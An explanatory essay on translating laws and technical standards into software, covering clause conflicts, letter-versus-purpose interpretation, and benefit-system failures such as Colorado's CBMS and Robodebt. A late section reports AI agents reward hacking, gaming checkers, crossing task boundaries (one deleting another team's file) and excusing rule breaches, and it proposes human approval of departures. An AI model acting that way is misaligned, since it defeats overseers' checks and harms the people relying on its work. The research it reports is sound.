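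Few of these cases meet the strict definition. "Potentially serious" means that doctors should avoid the combination or use it only with caution and monitoring, and they can often choose another drug. "Offer an SSRI" and "offer aspirin" are also logically compatible, so a solver would find a contradiction only if someone added a rule about the combination, which comes from a third document. Software that ran each guideline separately could therefore translate both correctly and still recommend a dangerous pair of drugs.

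### Which clause prevails

Lawyers have three common rules for deciding between conflicting provisions:

- The higher authority prevails, as when federal law overrides state law.
- The more specific provision prevails, because its drafters presumably had the particular case in mind.
- The later provision prevails, because it amends the earlier one.

These rules can contradict each other. In the invented hospital standard, the medicine store would need a key if the more specific clause 4 prevails, but not if the later clause 9 does. The same committee wrote both, so authority does not decide the matter. Courts often apply an earlier specific provision over a later general one, but this is only a presumption. The committee may have meant clause 9 to override clause 4, for example because someone had been locked in a store.

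A program that ranks clauses by date and one that ranks them by specificity would give opposite answers about this door, and neither would report a problem. Defeasible logic without a ranking would reach neither conclusion, which at least shows that something is missing. To apply the rules, a program also needs each clause's date and authority, which extraction systems do not always record.

The three rules are poorly suited to conflicts between separate documents. *Reconceptualizing Norm Conflict in International Law* argues that such techniques are justified only between norms that share a regulatory purpose, not merely because two norms apply to the same facts. A 2010 heart failure guideline does not amend a 2009 depression guideline, so a clinician has to weigh the treatments for the particular patient.

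### Asking a solver whether the clauses fit together

Once the clauses are in logic, a solver can check whether they are jointly satisfiable, meaning that they can all be true in the same situation. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine and ran this check with the solver Z3. Z3 found the requirements consistent. If they had not been, it would have returned a conflicting subset.

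That result is weaker than it seems, because a solver can satisfy conflicting rules by finding a situation in which one of them doesn't apply and is therefore vacuously true. Hall and Eiers ran four checks, which correspond to the first four questions below, and the two hospital clauses would pass all of them.

| Question for the solver | Answer for clauses 4 and 9 |
|---|---|
| Can all the rules be true together? | Yes, at a door to any other room |
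| Can the situation in each rule occur? | Yes |
| Is it possible to break each rule? | Yes |
| Does either rule follow from the other? | No |
| Can both rules be true at the door to a medicine store? | No |

Only the last question reveals the conflict, so a developer should have the solver assume that both clauses apply and then check whether anyone can satisfy both. Checking all 2,016 pairs of 64 requirements is little work for a solver.

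The checks flagged two dialysis requirements as redundant. One covers what happens when the conductivity of the dialysis fluid is outside the permitted range. Another requires the conductivity to stay within 12.5 to 16.0 millisiemens per centimeter, so the first never applies while the machine meets the second. But machines fail, and the first requirement is a duty that applies after a breach, like the duty to destroy food that has got warm. Hall and Eiers sensibly treat redundancy as a reason to review a requirement, not to delete it. The pairwise check would also flag these two requirements as conflicting, so someone has to set such duties aside.

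An undetected conflict can also undermine a guardrail. In classical logic, contradictory premises prove every conclusion (the principle of explosion). Hall and Eiers' system accepts an answer if the solver finds no situation that satisfies the rules but contradicts the answer. If the rules conflict in the case at hand, no situation satisfies them, so the system would accept any answer. It would confirm both that the medicine store's door needs a key and that it must not need one. Developers should check for conflicts before they rely on such proofs.

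A reported conflict may also come from the translation rather than the document. When Hall and Eiers had the model translate each of the 64 dialysis requirements five times, the translations of 12 requirements differed in meaning.

### Section 121 of the US tax code

The best-known attempt to find an inconsistency in a statute this way concerns section 121, the exemption for profit from selling a home. Couples who sell early for certain reasons, such as a new job, get a reduced exemption. The reduction applies to the $250,000 or $500,000 cap, "whichever is applicable", but the section leaves unclear which cap applies when only one spouse has met the two-year requirements.

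Suppose a husband has owned and lived in a house for years, and his wife has lived there for 12 months. Under one reading, each spouse has a separate cap:

250,000 × 24/24 + 250,000 × 12/24 = $375,000

Under the other reading, the couple have a joint cap of $500,000 × *m*/24, where *m* is the number of qualifying months. The statute gives no way to combine his 24 months with her 12.

| Way of combining the months | *m* | Joint cap |
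|---|---|---|
| Shorter period | 12 | $250,000 |
| Average | 18 | $375,000 |
| Longer period | 24 | $500,000 |

With the average, the readings always agree, because half of $500,000 per spouse is the same as two separate caps of $250,000.

None of the priority rules settles the question. Marks points out that Congress enacted the whole section at once and that its provisions are equally specific. The Treasury and the IRS have chosen the separate caps. That choice usually favors taxpayers, so few people can challenge it in court.

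Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency*, tested whether language models could find this problem. They gave GPT-4o three prompts, and it succeeded only with the one that quoted "whichever is applicable" and suggested that the phrase was inconsistent. When they added Prolog rules to the prompts, GPT-4o still succeeded with only one of the three. They ran each prompt only once, and GPT-4o is very old by late 2026.

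They then used GPT-5 to improve a Prolog version of the section. The finished program searched for cases where the readings differ. In one, a couple could exempt $489,583 under one reading and $479,167 under the other. With the shorter period, the readings differed whenever one spouse fell short of 24 months.

The program did not discover this inconsistency, although the paper's title refers to detecting inconsistency. Its first version contained only the reading with separate caps, so it could not show any disagreement. GPT-5 identified the missing reading by comparing the program with code published by the law professor Sarah Lawsky, which already contained both readings. The program then compared the two readings, much as Vernie and Grabmair compared encodings, instead of looking for clauses that nobody can satisfy together. It is useful for showing which taxpayers a known problem affects.

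In *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, Lawsky (2026) argues that Congress, courts and agencies should resolve inconsistencies in the law, and that code should implement what they decide. For a technical standard, the equivalent authority is the committee that wrote it.

### Keeping the text and requiring a witness

Solvers depend on a translation that may lose the difference between "should" and "may". Xie and colleagues avoided this by leaving the rules in English and having a language model look for conflicts. Their method, VeriSpec, has three steps:

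1. Claude Code splits the document into rules. Each rule records when it applies, what it requires and its level of authority, along with any examples, exceptions or guidance that affect its meaning.
2. A program groups rules that have the same authority and concern related topics, wherever they appear in the document.
3. Claude Opus 5 examines each group five times. To report a conflict, it has to describe a witness situation in which both rules apply, explain why no response can satisfy both, and show that the surrounding text does not resolve the problem.

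They applied this method to the August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. The spec yielded 405 rules, or more than 80,000 pairs, but grouping the rules reduced the work to 32 sets of 5 to 26 rules. The model reported 13 possible conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five. The search cost about $56.

| Method | Reported | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches the whole document | 9 | 0 |
| Single prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 |
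| Text divided by section, witness required | 10 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by section, witness required | 8 | 1 |
| Rules grouped by topic, no witness required | 221 | 3 |
| VeriSpec: grouped by topic, witness required | 13 | 5 |

Grouping rules by topic mattered because four of the five confirmed conflicts were between rules in different parts of the document. Requiring a witness removed most of the false alarms, many of which came from overlooking an exception or a response that would have satisfied both rules. But eight of VeriSpec's 13 reports were wrong, so people have to check each one.

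These are the confirmed cases:

| Situation | One rule | The other rule |
|---|---|---|
| A local law requires the model to leave something out and forbids mentioning the omission | Obey local law | Tell the user about legally required omissions |
| A user wants comments added to faulty code, and only the code returned | Do not change anything else | Code should typically run |
| A program needs a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" | Translate without comment | Point out false premises |
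| A user wants a fictional speech in favor of slavery | State clearly that such abuses are wrong | Write fiction without imposing a view |
| A parent who has endangered a child asks for reassurance | The model may be polite to avoid causing distress | Do not flatter |

The first case is the clearest. The last case is not a conflict under Xie and colleagues' own definition, because the model can satisfy both rules by not using the permission. The word "typically" in the second case also allows the model to return the faulty code unchanged. OpenAI responded positively to the reports and began internal discussions, but it did not necessarily accept all five.

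VeriSpec's explanations are arguments rather than proofs, and it checks for conflicts only between pairs of rules in the same group. Xie and colleagues have not tried it on a technical standard, where the context that resolves a conflict may be in another document.

### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to look for problems in how models behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had language models write requests that set two values against each other, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. This produced more than 300,000 distinct scenarios, which the researchers gave to 12 models.

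Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it). The disagreement on a scenario is the larger of the two values' standard deviations across the 12 scores. If six answers score 6 on that value and six score 3, the disagreement is 1.5, the threshold Zhang and colleagues used for high disagreement. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial disagreement.

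To see whether disagreement between models pointed to faults in the Model Spec, three judge models checked answers from five OpenAI models against it. All five answers failed or were doubtful in 1.1 percent of randomly chosen scenarios. The figure was 5.1 percent in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with each other, and 9.7 percent in those with the most disagreement.

Disagreement helps to find scenarios worth examining, but it is only indirect evidence of a conflict. If at least one of the five answers complied with the Model Spec, it was possible to satisfy its rules in that scenario. By the judges' majority verdicts, at least one answer complied in about nine in ten of the scenarios with the most disagreement. In the rest, all five failed, but a sixth might have complied. The judges were also unreliable, with a kappa of only 0.42.

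Models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the document. The 12 models came from four companies, which train them differently, and Xie and colleagues note that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used for a given model. Models can also disagree without breaking the rules. When a user asked how to make weapons for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives, and the judges considered all the answers compliant.

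A search for disagreement between models would miss problems where the models all respond the same way. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, this broke the Model Spec's rule about presenting any point of view on request and exposed a tension between that rule and the spec's rules on accuracy.

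### Drafting errors in Chinese standards

It is hard to tell how many conflicts any of these methods miss, because nobody has a complete list of the conflicts in the Model Spec or any other large standard. GB/T-Bench, a benchmark of Chinese national standards by Wang and colleagues, avoids this problem by planting known errors. Its 25 types of error concern structure, scope, the strength of verbs, terminology and references. None is a conflict between two requirements, so a model could find every planted error and still fail to notice when two clauses conflict.

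The results do show how well models compare distant parts of a long document, which finding conflicts also requires. The best results were 76 percent of errors found for structural errors, such as wrongly numbered headings, and 60 percent for references. Terms used in ways that departed from their definitions were much harder to find. Each document contained 15 errors on average, and GPT-5.6 found at least ten of them in 22 percent of documents, compared with 85 percent for human reviewers.

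The published shares of documents for the newest models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, are all multiples of 1/46, so Wang and colleagues apparently tested them on only 46 of the benchmark's 488 standards. GPT-5.5's shares are consistent with testing on all 488, and it found almost as many errors as GPT-5.6.

The benchmark also penalizes false alarms only lightly. A model that reports 100 errors matching no planted one loses only 7.5 percent of its overall score, and the main results do not include precision. False alarms were the main difficulty in the Model Spec, where a search without witnesses produced 218 of them. A high score on GB/T-Bench therefore would not show that a model's reports were worth a committee's time.

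Developers could adapt the method by planting pairs of conflicting clauses in a standard, each with a situation that demonstrates the conflict, to measure how many conflicts a tool misses. They could also plant pairs that appear to conflict but don't, because an exception elsewhere resolves them, to measure how often the tool raises a false alarm.

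## The wording of a rule and its purpose

A clause can be clear and compatible with every other clause, yet still give a result that its drafters would not have wanted. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. A program that applies the rule as written will turn away a blind customer's quiet guide dog and admit a noisy pet monkey. A language model may consider the rule's purpose instead, which gives a better result here but can cause serious errors in other cases.

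### Rules that cover too much and too little

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer used a ban on dogs in restaurants in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) to explain why nearly every rule has this problem. A drafter who wants to prevent something, such as disturbance, writes the rule about a feature that often accompanies it, such as being a dog. Because the two do not always occur together, the rule is over-inclusive (it covers harmless cases) and under-inclusive (it misses harmful ones). Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, used these four cases in an experiment:

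| Who enters the restaurant | Breaks the wording | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind customer with a guide dog | Yes | No (over-inclusion) |
| A customer with a naughty monkey | No | Yes (under-inclusion) |
| Colleagues meeting over dinner | No | No |

This differs from open texture, because nobody doubts that a guide dog is a dog.

Drafters often base a rule on a feature that only roughly matches its purpose, because the feature is easier to check. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) gives the example of disabled parking. An officer can see a permit on a windshield but cannot examine every driver, so the law refers to permits, and some healthy drivers exploit that. The 1:12 slope limit for wheelchair ramps is a similar compromise. An inspector can measure a slope but cannot test every future visitor,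 so the limit is the same for a strong wheelchair user who may manage 1:10 easily and a weaker one who may struggle on a long ramp at 1:12.

### The truck on the pedestal

Hart's rule against vehicles in the park began a dispute with another legal philosopher, Lon Fuller, in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. Hart argued that judges can apply the settled core of such a rule without considering its purpose, which they need to consider only at the edges. Fuller replied with a case from the core, in which local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but Fuller thought nobody could say whether the rule excludes it without considering the rule's purpose.

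Fuller's second example was a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning dozes off sitting upright. Another man brings a blanket and pillow and settles down for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept in the station, though the law was presumably aimed at people like the second man.

Schauer answered that the truck shows how a clear rule can produce a bad result and still be clear. Whether an official may set the rule aside is a separate question about that official's powers. Hart conceded in 1983 that a legal system can use a rule's obvious purpose to decide what its words mean, so his later view leaves room for Fuller's approach.

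A program compiled from the vehicle rule would report the memorial as a violation. That does little harm if the report goes to a park official, who can ignore it. If the developer has the program issue fines automatically, nobody has the power to make an exception.

### Arguments for the text and for the purpose

Following the text makes results predictable. An architect can design to a slope of 1:12, but designing to "a slope that wheelchair users find manageable" would mean guessing what the inspector thinks. Fuller's supporters can reply that people also expect officials to be sensible. A blind customer expects the restaurant to admit a guide dog, so a literal reading would surprise them. That reply works only where almost everybody agrees on the rule's purpose.

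The text also supports equal treatment, since two owners with identical ramps receive the same verdict. But a rule can treat people alike when they differ in the respect that matters, as the two men in the station do. Schauer's defenders have to accept some results like that in order to have rules.

A third argument is that officials who may look past the words can do so selectively. Garcia and colleagues warn that police might hold people who look foreign to the letter of the law while judging others by its spirit. Literal rules make the decision easier to check, since anyone can compare the recorded speed with the limit, although they don't remove this danger, because officers still choose whom to stop.

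The main argument for following a rule's purpose over its wording is that drafters can't foresee every case, and in the cases they miss, a literal reading may harm the people the rule is supposed to help. Schauer replies that a rule has no force of its own if decision-makers set it aside whenever its purpose favors a different result. They are then applying the purpose directly, and can make the mistakes the rule was meant to prevent.

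The U.S. Access Board's *Guide to the ADA Accessibility Standards* explains that a transfer shower, where a wheelchair user moves onto a seat, has to measure exactly 36 by 36 inches because extra width makes the grab bars harder to use from the seat. Without that explanation, a designer might wrongly conclude that a wider stall improves access because it gives more room. A language model could easily make the same argument, and it would sound convincing.

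Most clauses also serve more than one purpose. If the ramp clause were only meant to make access easy, the drafters could have chosen a gentler limit than 1:12. They presumably also considered cost and space, and chose 1:12 as a compromise. A model told only to "promote accessibility" could not derive that limit.

### Standards that provide for their own purpose

Standards often specify when something other than their detailed rules is acceptable. In those cases, following the purpose is part of following the standard, so a developer doesn't have to choose between text and purpose. A formalization that leaves out such a provision is unfaithful.

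Performance-based building codes state the result that a building has to achieve. Australia's National Construction Code sets performance requirements and also gives detailed "deemed-to-satisfy" provisions. A builder can follow the details or show that another solution achieves the required performance. Let D mean that a design meets the detailed provisions and P that it meets the performance requirement. The code establishes that

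- if D, then P.

It does not establish that

- if not D, then not P.

A program compiled from the detailed provisions can therefore show that a design complies, but not that it fails to comply. When D is false, the program should output "compliance not shown" and the performance requirement that somebody still has to assess.

Section 103 of the ADA Standards has the same logical form. It accepts alternatives that give substantially equivalent or greater access, which is called equivalent facilitation. The Access Board's guide compares alternatives on accessibility, usability, convenience and reliability, and generally excludes those that are temporary or portable or that require help from others. It describes the provision as a way to accommodate good-faith innovations, and warns against using it to excuse oversights in design or construction. A contractor who has mistakenly built the library's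 ramp at 1:10 therefore can't justify it by calling it equivalent.

Programmers can write some equivalences into a program in advance. According to the US Justice Department's manual for businesses, reproduced in Corada's *Title III Technical Assistance Manual*, an earlier version of the ADA Standards let hotels keep portable text telephones at the desk instead of installing one beside a pay phone, if guests could get them 24 hours a day and the hotel met certain other conditions. A program can check a condition such as 24-hour access, but it cannot decide whether a new invention is as good as a ramp.

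NICE gives clinicians more freedom. It expects them to take its recommendations fully into account but does not make them mandatory, and the recommendations do not override clinicians' responsibility to make decisions appropriate to the individual patient. A program that logs every departure from a recommendation as an error therefore misrepresents the guideline.

| Provision | Who accepts an alternative | What a compiled rule should return if its conditions fail |
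|---|---|---|
| Performance-based code | The authority that approves the building | "Compliance not shown", with the performance requirement |
| Section 103, public transit | A federal transport agency | "Fails", unless the agency has issued a determination |
| Section 103, most other buildings | The owner, who must prove equivalence if challenged | "Does not meet this clause", with a request for evidence |
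| NICE recommendation | The clinician, with the patient | The clinician's alternative, with the reason |

### How people judge the letter and the spirit

It helps to know whether people follow a rule's wording or its purpose before asking the same about language models. Garcia and colleagues ran five online studies. Three compared pairs of situations and asked participants to imagine themselves as the driver.

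| Situation | Illegal | Against the law's intention | Deserves a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at 57 mph where the limit is 55 | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| Driving at 87 mph on the same road | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| Parking over a painted line, next to a wall | 87% | 52% | 52% |
| Parking over a painted line, into another space | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| Disabled driver in a disabled space, without the required plate | 83% | 37% | 57% |
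| Non-disabled driver in a disabled space, with the plate | 23% | 80% | 33% |

People distinguish "illegal" from "deserves a ticket". Three quarters thought driving at 57 was illegal, but none thought it deserved a ticket. A developer can therefore expect different answers to "Does this ramp comply with section 405.2?" and "Is this ramp acceptable?", from people and perhaps from models trained on their writing.

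Garcia and colleagues emphasize the spirit of the law, but the letter mattered too. In the disabled parking study, more people wanted a ticket for the driver who broke only the wording than for the one who defeated only the purpose. That study had 60 participants, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The speeding comparison is also imperfect, because the faster driver was much further over the limit.

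### Whether models judge by wording or purpose

In Nunes and colleagues' first experiment, 115 people and four older models rated whether somebody had broken a rule, on a scale from 1 to 7. The rules concerned dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park, shoes indoors and shooting wild animals. Each had four versions, like those in the restaurant table. Some participants and model runs received published stories, and others received new ones that the models could not have seen in training.

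Wording and purpose both affected the judgments of people and of all four models. The wording had slightly less effect on all of them in the new stories. The researchers had not predicted this, and it is hard to explain if the models were only repeating memorized answers.

A second experiment used four newer, smaller models and varied the instructions and the rating scale. The correlation between the models' average ratings and people's was at least 0.78, with a median of 0.91. These figures are less impressive than they look, because in half of the cases wording and purpose point the same way. In earlier human data that Nunes and colleagues reuse, breaking the wording raised the share of people who saw a violation by 66 percentage points when they had to wait before answering, and defeating the purpose raised it by 24. If nothing else affected the answers, a model that ignored purpose entirely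 would still have a correlation with those people of

0.66 / √(0.66² + 0.24²) ≈ 0.94.

The better evidence is that purpose had its own effect on every model tested, under every set of instructions.

People who had only four seconds to answer gave less weight to the wording (48 points) and more to the purpose (39). The researchers told models about the same time limits, but didn't change how long the models could compute. This had no effect on some models, but Gemini 1.5 Pro judged cases that broke only the wording to be violations 54 percent of the time when told to hurry and 70 percent when told to reflect. A careless line in a prompt can therefore change how literally a model applies a rule.

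Nunes and colleagues also tested five models available in July 2026 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For most, including GPT-5.5, more reasoning did not detectably change the effect of wording. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect fell from 79 points to 69, so more deliberation made it less literal, whereas it had made people more literal. A developer who raises the reasoning setting to get more careful answers should check whether the verdicts on clear violations stay the same.

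The models' answers varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the average standard deviation was 1.16 points for people and 0.57 to 0.70 for the models, but the difference was statistically significant for only two of the four models. A model may therefore keep giving the same answer where people are divided.

Other research gives less reason to rely on models. Some US judges had proposed using models to answer questions about the ordinary meaning of legal language. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) compared models' answers to such questions with people's and found a moderate correlation at best, which the paper argues is too weak for legal use. The questions may explain much of the difference in results, since it is harder to judge whether a borderline object falls under a word than whether a guide dog disturbs a restaurant.

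In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models applied 56 written principles for AI behavior. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. For two very general principles, on equality and on benefiting humanity, this happened in more than 85 percent of scenarios. On average, the models leaned towards broad readings, but reading a rule broadly is different from following its purpose. Following the purpose of the dog rule would mean reading it more narrowly to admit the guide dog and more broadly to exclude the monkey.

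None of these experiments used a technical standard, where a clause may set an exact limit and a separate provision may allow alternatives. A compliance system also shouldn't aim to match public judgment. Most people would forgive a driver for going 2 mph over the limit, but an architect's client needs to know that a 1:11 ramp in a new building doesn't comply.

### Satisfying the check and defeating the aim

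An agent can also be too literal, and a capable one may search for ways to pass a check without achieving the check's purpose. This is a form of reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Drafters usually make rules over-inclusive or under-inclusive by accident, but an agent under pressure to pass will look for cases that a rule should cover but doesn't.

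Suppose a ramp checker skips any surface labeled "landing". An agent whose drawing fails could relabel the steepest part of the ramp as a landing, and the drawing would pass with the slope unchanged. The ramp would still violate section 405.2, so the gap is between the check and the standard, and the developer can close it by fixing the checker. The non-disabled driver with the disabled plate complies with the rule but not with its purpose, and only whoever writes the rule can close that gap.

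Recent agents differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) puts the rate at 4.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file that another team was still using.

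The tracker's score combines tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. Only the second is a clear case of following a task's wording while defeating its purpose, so the overall rate doesn't show how often a model would exploit a loophole in a standard. The estimates are also uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 percent, the range was 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Still, the difference between 1 percent and 60 percent is large enough to matter when choosing a model.

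Instructions and examples affect cheating too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33 percent cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent of the agents who saw it still cheated. A design agent should therefore not be told that any drawing that passes the checker is good enough, or shown a list of tricks that other agents have tried.

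### Departures with a reason and an approver

Some departures from the text are justified, but the agent that benefits from a departure should not approve it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating in its security tests if it went outside the task's permitted scope or took an action the rules explicitly prohibited. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models tested did so and, when asked afterwards, called it wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions and treated them as acceptable. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. An agent's written reason for a departure is therefore useful information, but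 it does not authorize the departure.

A guardrail can enforce this separation by allowing an action only if

- the action complies with the text as compiled, or
- an authorized person has approved a departure from that clause, for that case and that action.

The agent can request a departure, but it has to wait for an answer. Its request should identify the clause, the provision that allows alternatives, and the evidence that the alternative meets that provision's test. If the form has a field for a justification, the agent might write that the wider shower improves access by adding space. A field for the distance from the seat to each grab bar would expose the problem more reliably.

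Who counts as authorized depends on the standard, and seniority alone is not enough. For transit facilities under the US Department of Transportation's version of the ADA Standards, the head of the relevant federal agency must issue a determination with an assistant secretary's agreement, and the guardrail can require that document. A city official can sometimes waive the local building code, but the U.S. Access Board notes that a local waiver does not remove the duty to comply with the ADA Standards. A guardrail that accepted "approved by the building department" for every clause would therefore let ADA violations through.

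The Justice Department's regulations, which cover most other buildings, provide no such approval process. The owner decides whether a design is equivalent, and has to prove it if somebody complains or sues. The Access Board advises owners to use independent research and reliable data, consult disability groups and people with a range of disabilities, and document the effort thoroughly. Before a drawing goes out, a company could require its agent to attach this documentation and a named manager to accept responsibility. The manager may want the cheaper design, so an outside accessibility specialist should also review the evidence.

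NICE recommendations leave the decision to the clinician and patient, so the software should not require a supervisor's approval to depart from one. It should accept the clinician's choice and ask for a short reason, such as "patient declined the scan". If many clinicians record the same reason for departing from a recommendation, NICE has evidence that the recommendation may need a new exception.

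## Failures in turning law into software

In the 1970s, American benefit agencies began using computers to help decide cases, and many now leave most of the work to software. Some of this software has for years subjected hundreds of thousands of people to rules that no legislature passed.

Software can produce an unlawful result because of its programming or because of the policy behind it. As before, S(c) is what the law requires in case c and B(c) is what the software does. Let P(c) be what the agency has decided to do. In a translation error, the programmers have not built what the agency wanted, so B(c) differs from P(c). If the agency adopts an unlawful rule, P(c) differs from S(c), and accurate programming reproduces the mistake. Testing the software against the agency's specification can expose a translation error but not an unlawful policy.

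### Colorado's benefits system

In September 2004, Colorado launched the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS) to decide who could receive food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. State programmers wrote the rules into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. *Technological Due Process* (Citron, 2008) reports that the tables contained more than 900 incorrect rules between the launch and April 2007. The count relies heavily on the notes the state issued when it corrected the tables, so it probably omits errors nobody had found.

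| What the law provided | What CBMS did |
|---|---|
| No such income or asset limits for patients with breast or cervical cancer | Denied Medicaid to patients above the limits |
| A drug conviction bars someone from food stamps only if the court found misuse of food stamps | Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems |
| Pregnant women can get Medicaid wherever they live | Denied it to women "not in an approved facility" |
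| Telephone charges count as a household expense | Refused to count phone bills |
| College students have to work 20 hours a week to get food stamps | Gave food stamps to students who worked less |

The coded version of the cancer rule had an extra condition, and the coded drug rule was missing one. The coded student rule was too generous, so someone checking only for wrongful denials would have missed the error.

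In 2005 the state commissioned a review from Deloitte, which blamed some of the errors on programmers who had misinterpreted the policy. Citron adds that programmers prefer questions with yes-or-no answers and may leave out exceptions that are hard to encode. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) likewise attributes wrong rules in benefits software mostly to mistakes and inattention. EDS did not test whether the rules matched the policy, and Colorado piloted the system in a few counties for only 20 days before using it statewide.

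CBMS made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The error rate for food stamps rose from 2.9 percent before the launch to 7.4 percent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 percent. Some of these errors may have come from wrong data rather than wrong rules. The people affected could not tell which was at fault, because CBMS kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Compiled rules are easier to audit than a model's judgment only if the software keeps such a record.

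County workers reviewed the results before they became final, but this prevented few of the errors. Citron attributes this to automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. That can't be the whole explanation, because many workers knew that the system was wrong. Officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds, and staff entered fictitious data to make the program reach the right result. A worker could help one applicant this way but could not correct the rule. The fictitious data also stayed in the applicant's file, where it could cause a new error after somebody corrected the rule.

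The wrong rules came to light because the failure was so large. Residents sued, newspapers reported individual cases, and the federal government demanded more than $10 million for overpaid food stamps. Citron argues that the invalid rules might have remained hidden if the system had failed less badly. Even after the *Denver Post* described the cancer rule in May 2005, the state did not fix it until March 2007.

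Citron also describes failures caused by mistakes in a form or menu. Florida law allowed relatives to apply on a child's behalf, but the state's online application had no option for this, and there was no other way to apply. New York's system left "battered qualifying alien" off a list of choices, which shut those applicants out of food stamps. Checking the eligibility rules would not have revealed either problem, because these applicants never reached the rules. Testers therefore need to try applying as a person who qualifies.

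### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and demanded that people repay benefits they had supposedly received in error. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023; opening chapters reprinted in the *Tasmanian Times*) explains how the scheme departed from the Social Security Act 1991, under which the benefit for each fortnight depends on what the person actually earned in that fortnight. The software took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, often as one figure for the whole year, and divided it evenly among the fortnights. If the average was high enough to reduce the benefit and the person had not explained the difference, the software recorded a debt.

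Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on a benefit of $600 a fortnight. For simplicity, suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight while working | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Income per fortnight while on benefit | $0 | $1,000 |
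| Benefit due per fortnight while on benefit | $600 | $150 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

This person reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but the averaged figures produce a debt of $5,850 (13 × $450). The scheme could also add a 10 percent penalty. Averaging is accurate only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on benefits don't. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher, called the method "completely flawed" in a report described by the ANU Reporter.

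The department had rarely used averaging before. According to the LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, the department usually did so with the recipient's agreement and with other information suggesting that the result was reliable. Staff used to review about 20,000 cases a year in which tax records and declared income differed, checking the file and asking employers for details. Robodebt was meant to review 866,857 cases, mostly without staff, and it treated the average as correct unless the recipient disproved it.

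The software in effect treated a missing reply as proof of a debt, although the pilots had shown that only about 40 percent of people made contact. Some letters went to addresses people had left years earlier. The department's website had told recipients to keep payslips for six months, but the scheme asked about income from up to five years before.

Robodebt had ordinary software faults too. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice when employers' names did not match. Fixing these faults would have left the main problem, averaging, which the department had chosen deliberately. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal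 that went to Cabinet the next month didn't mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. Better programming could not have prevented either deception. The report found that four other people whom the Royal Commission had referred had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

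The Robodebt scheme continued until late 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful and the Federal Court ruled against it. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people and agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims, which may include people who received a demand but never paid.

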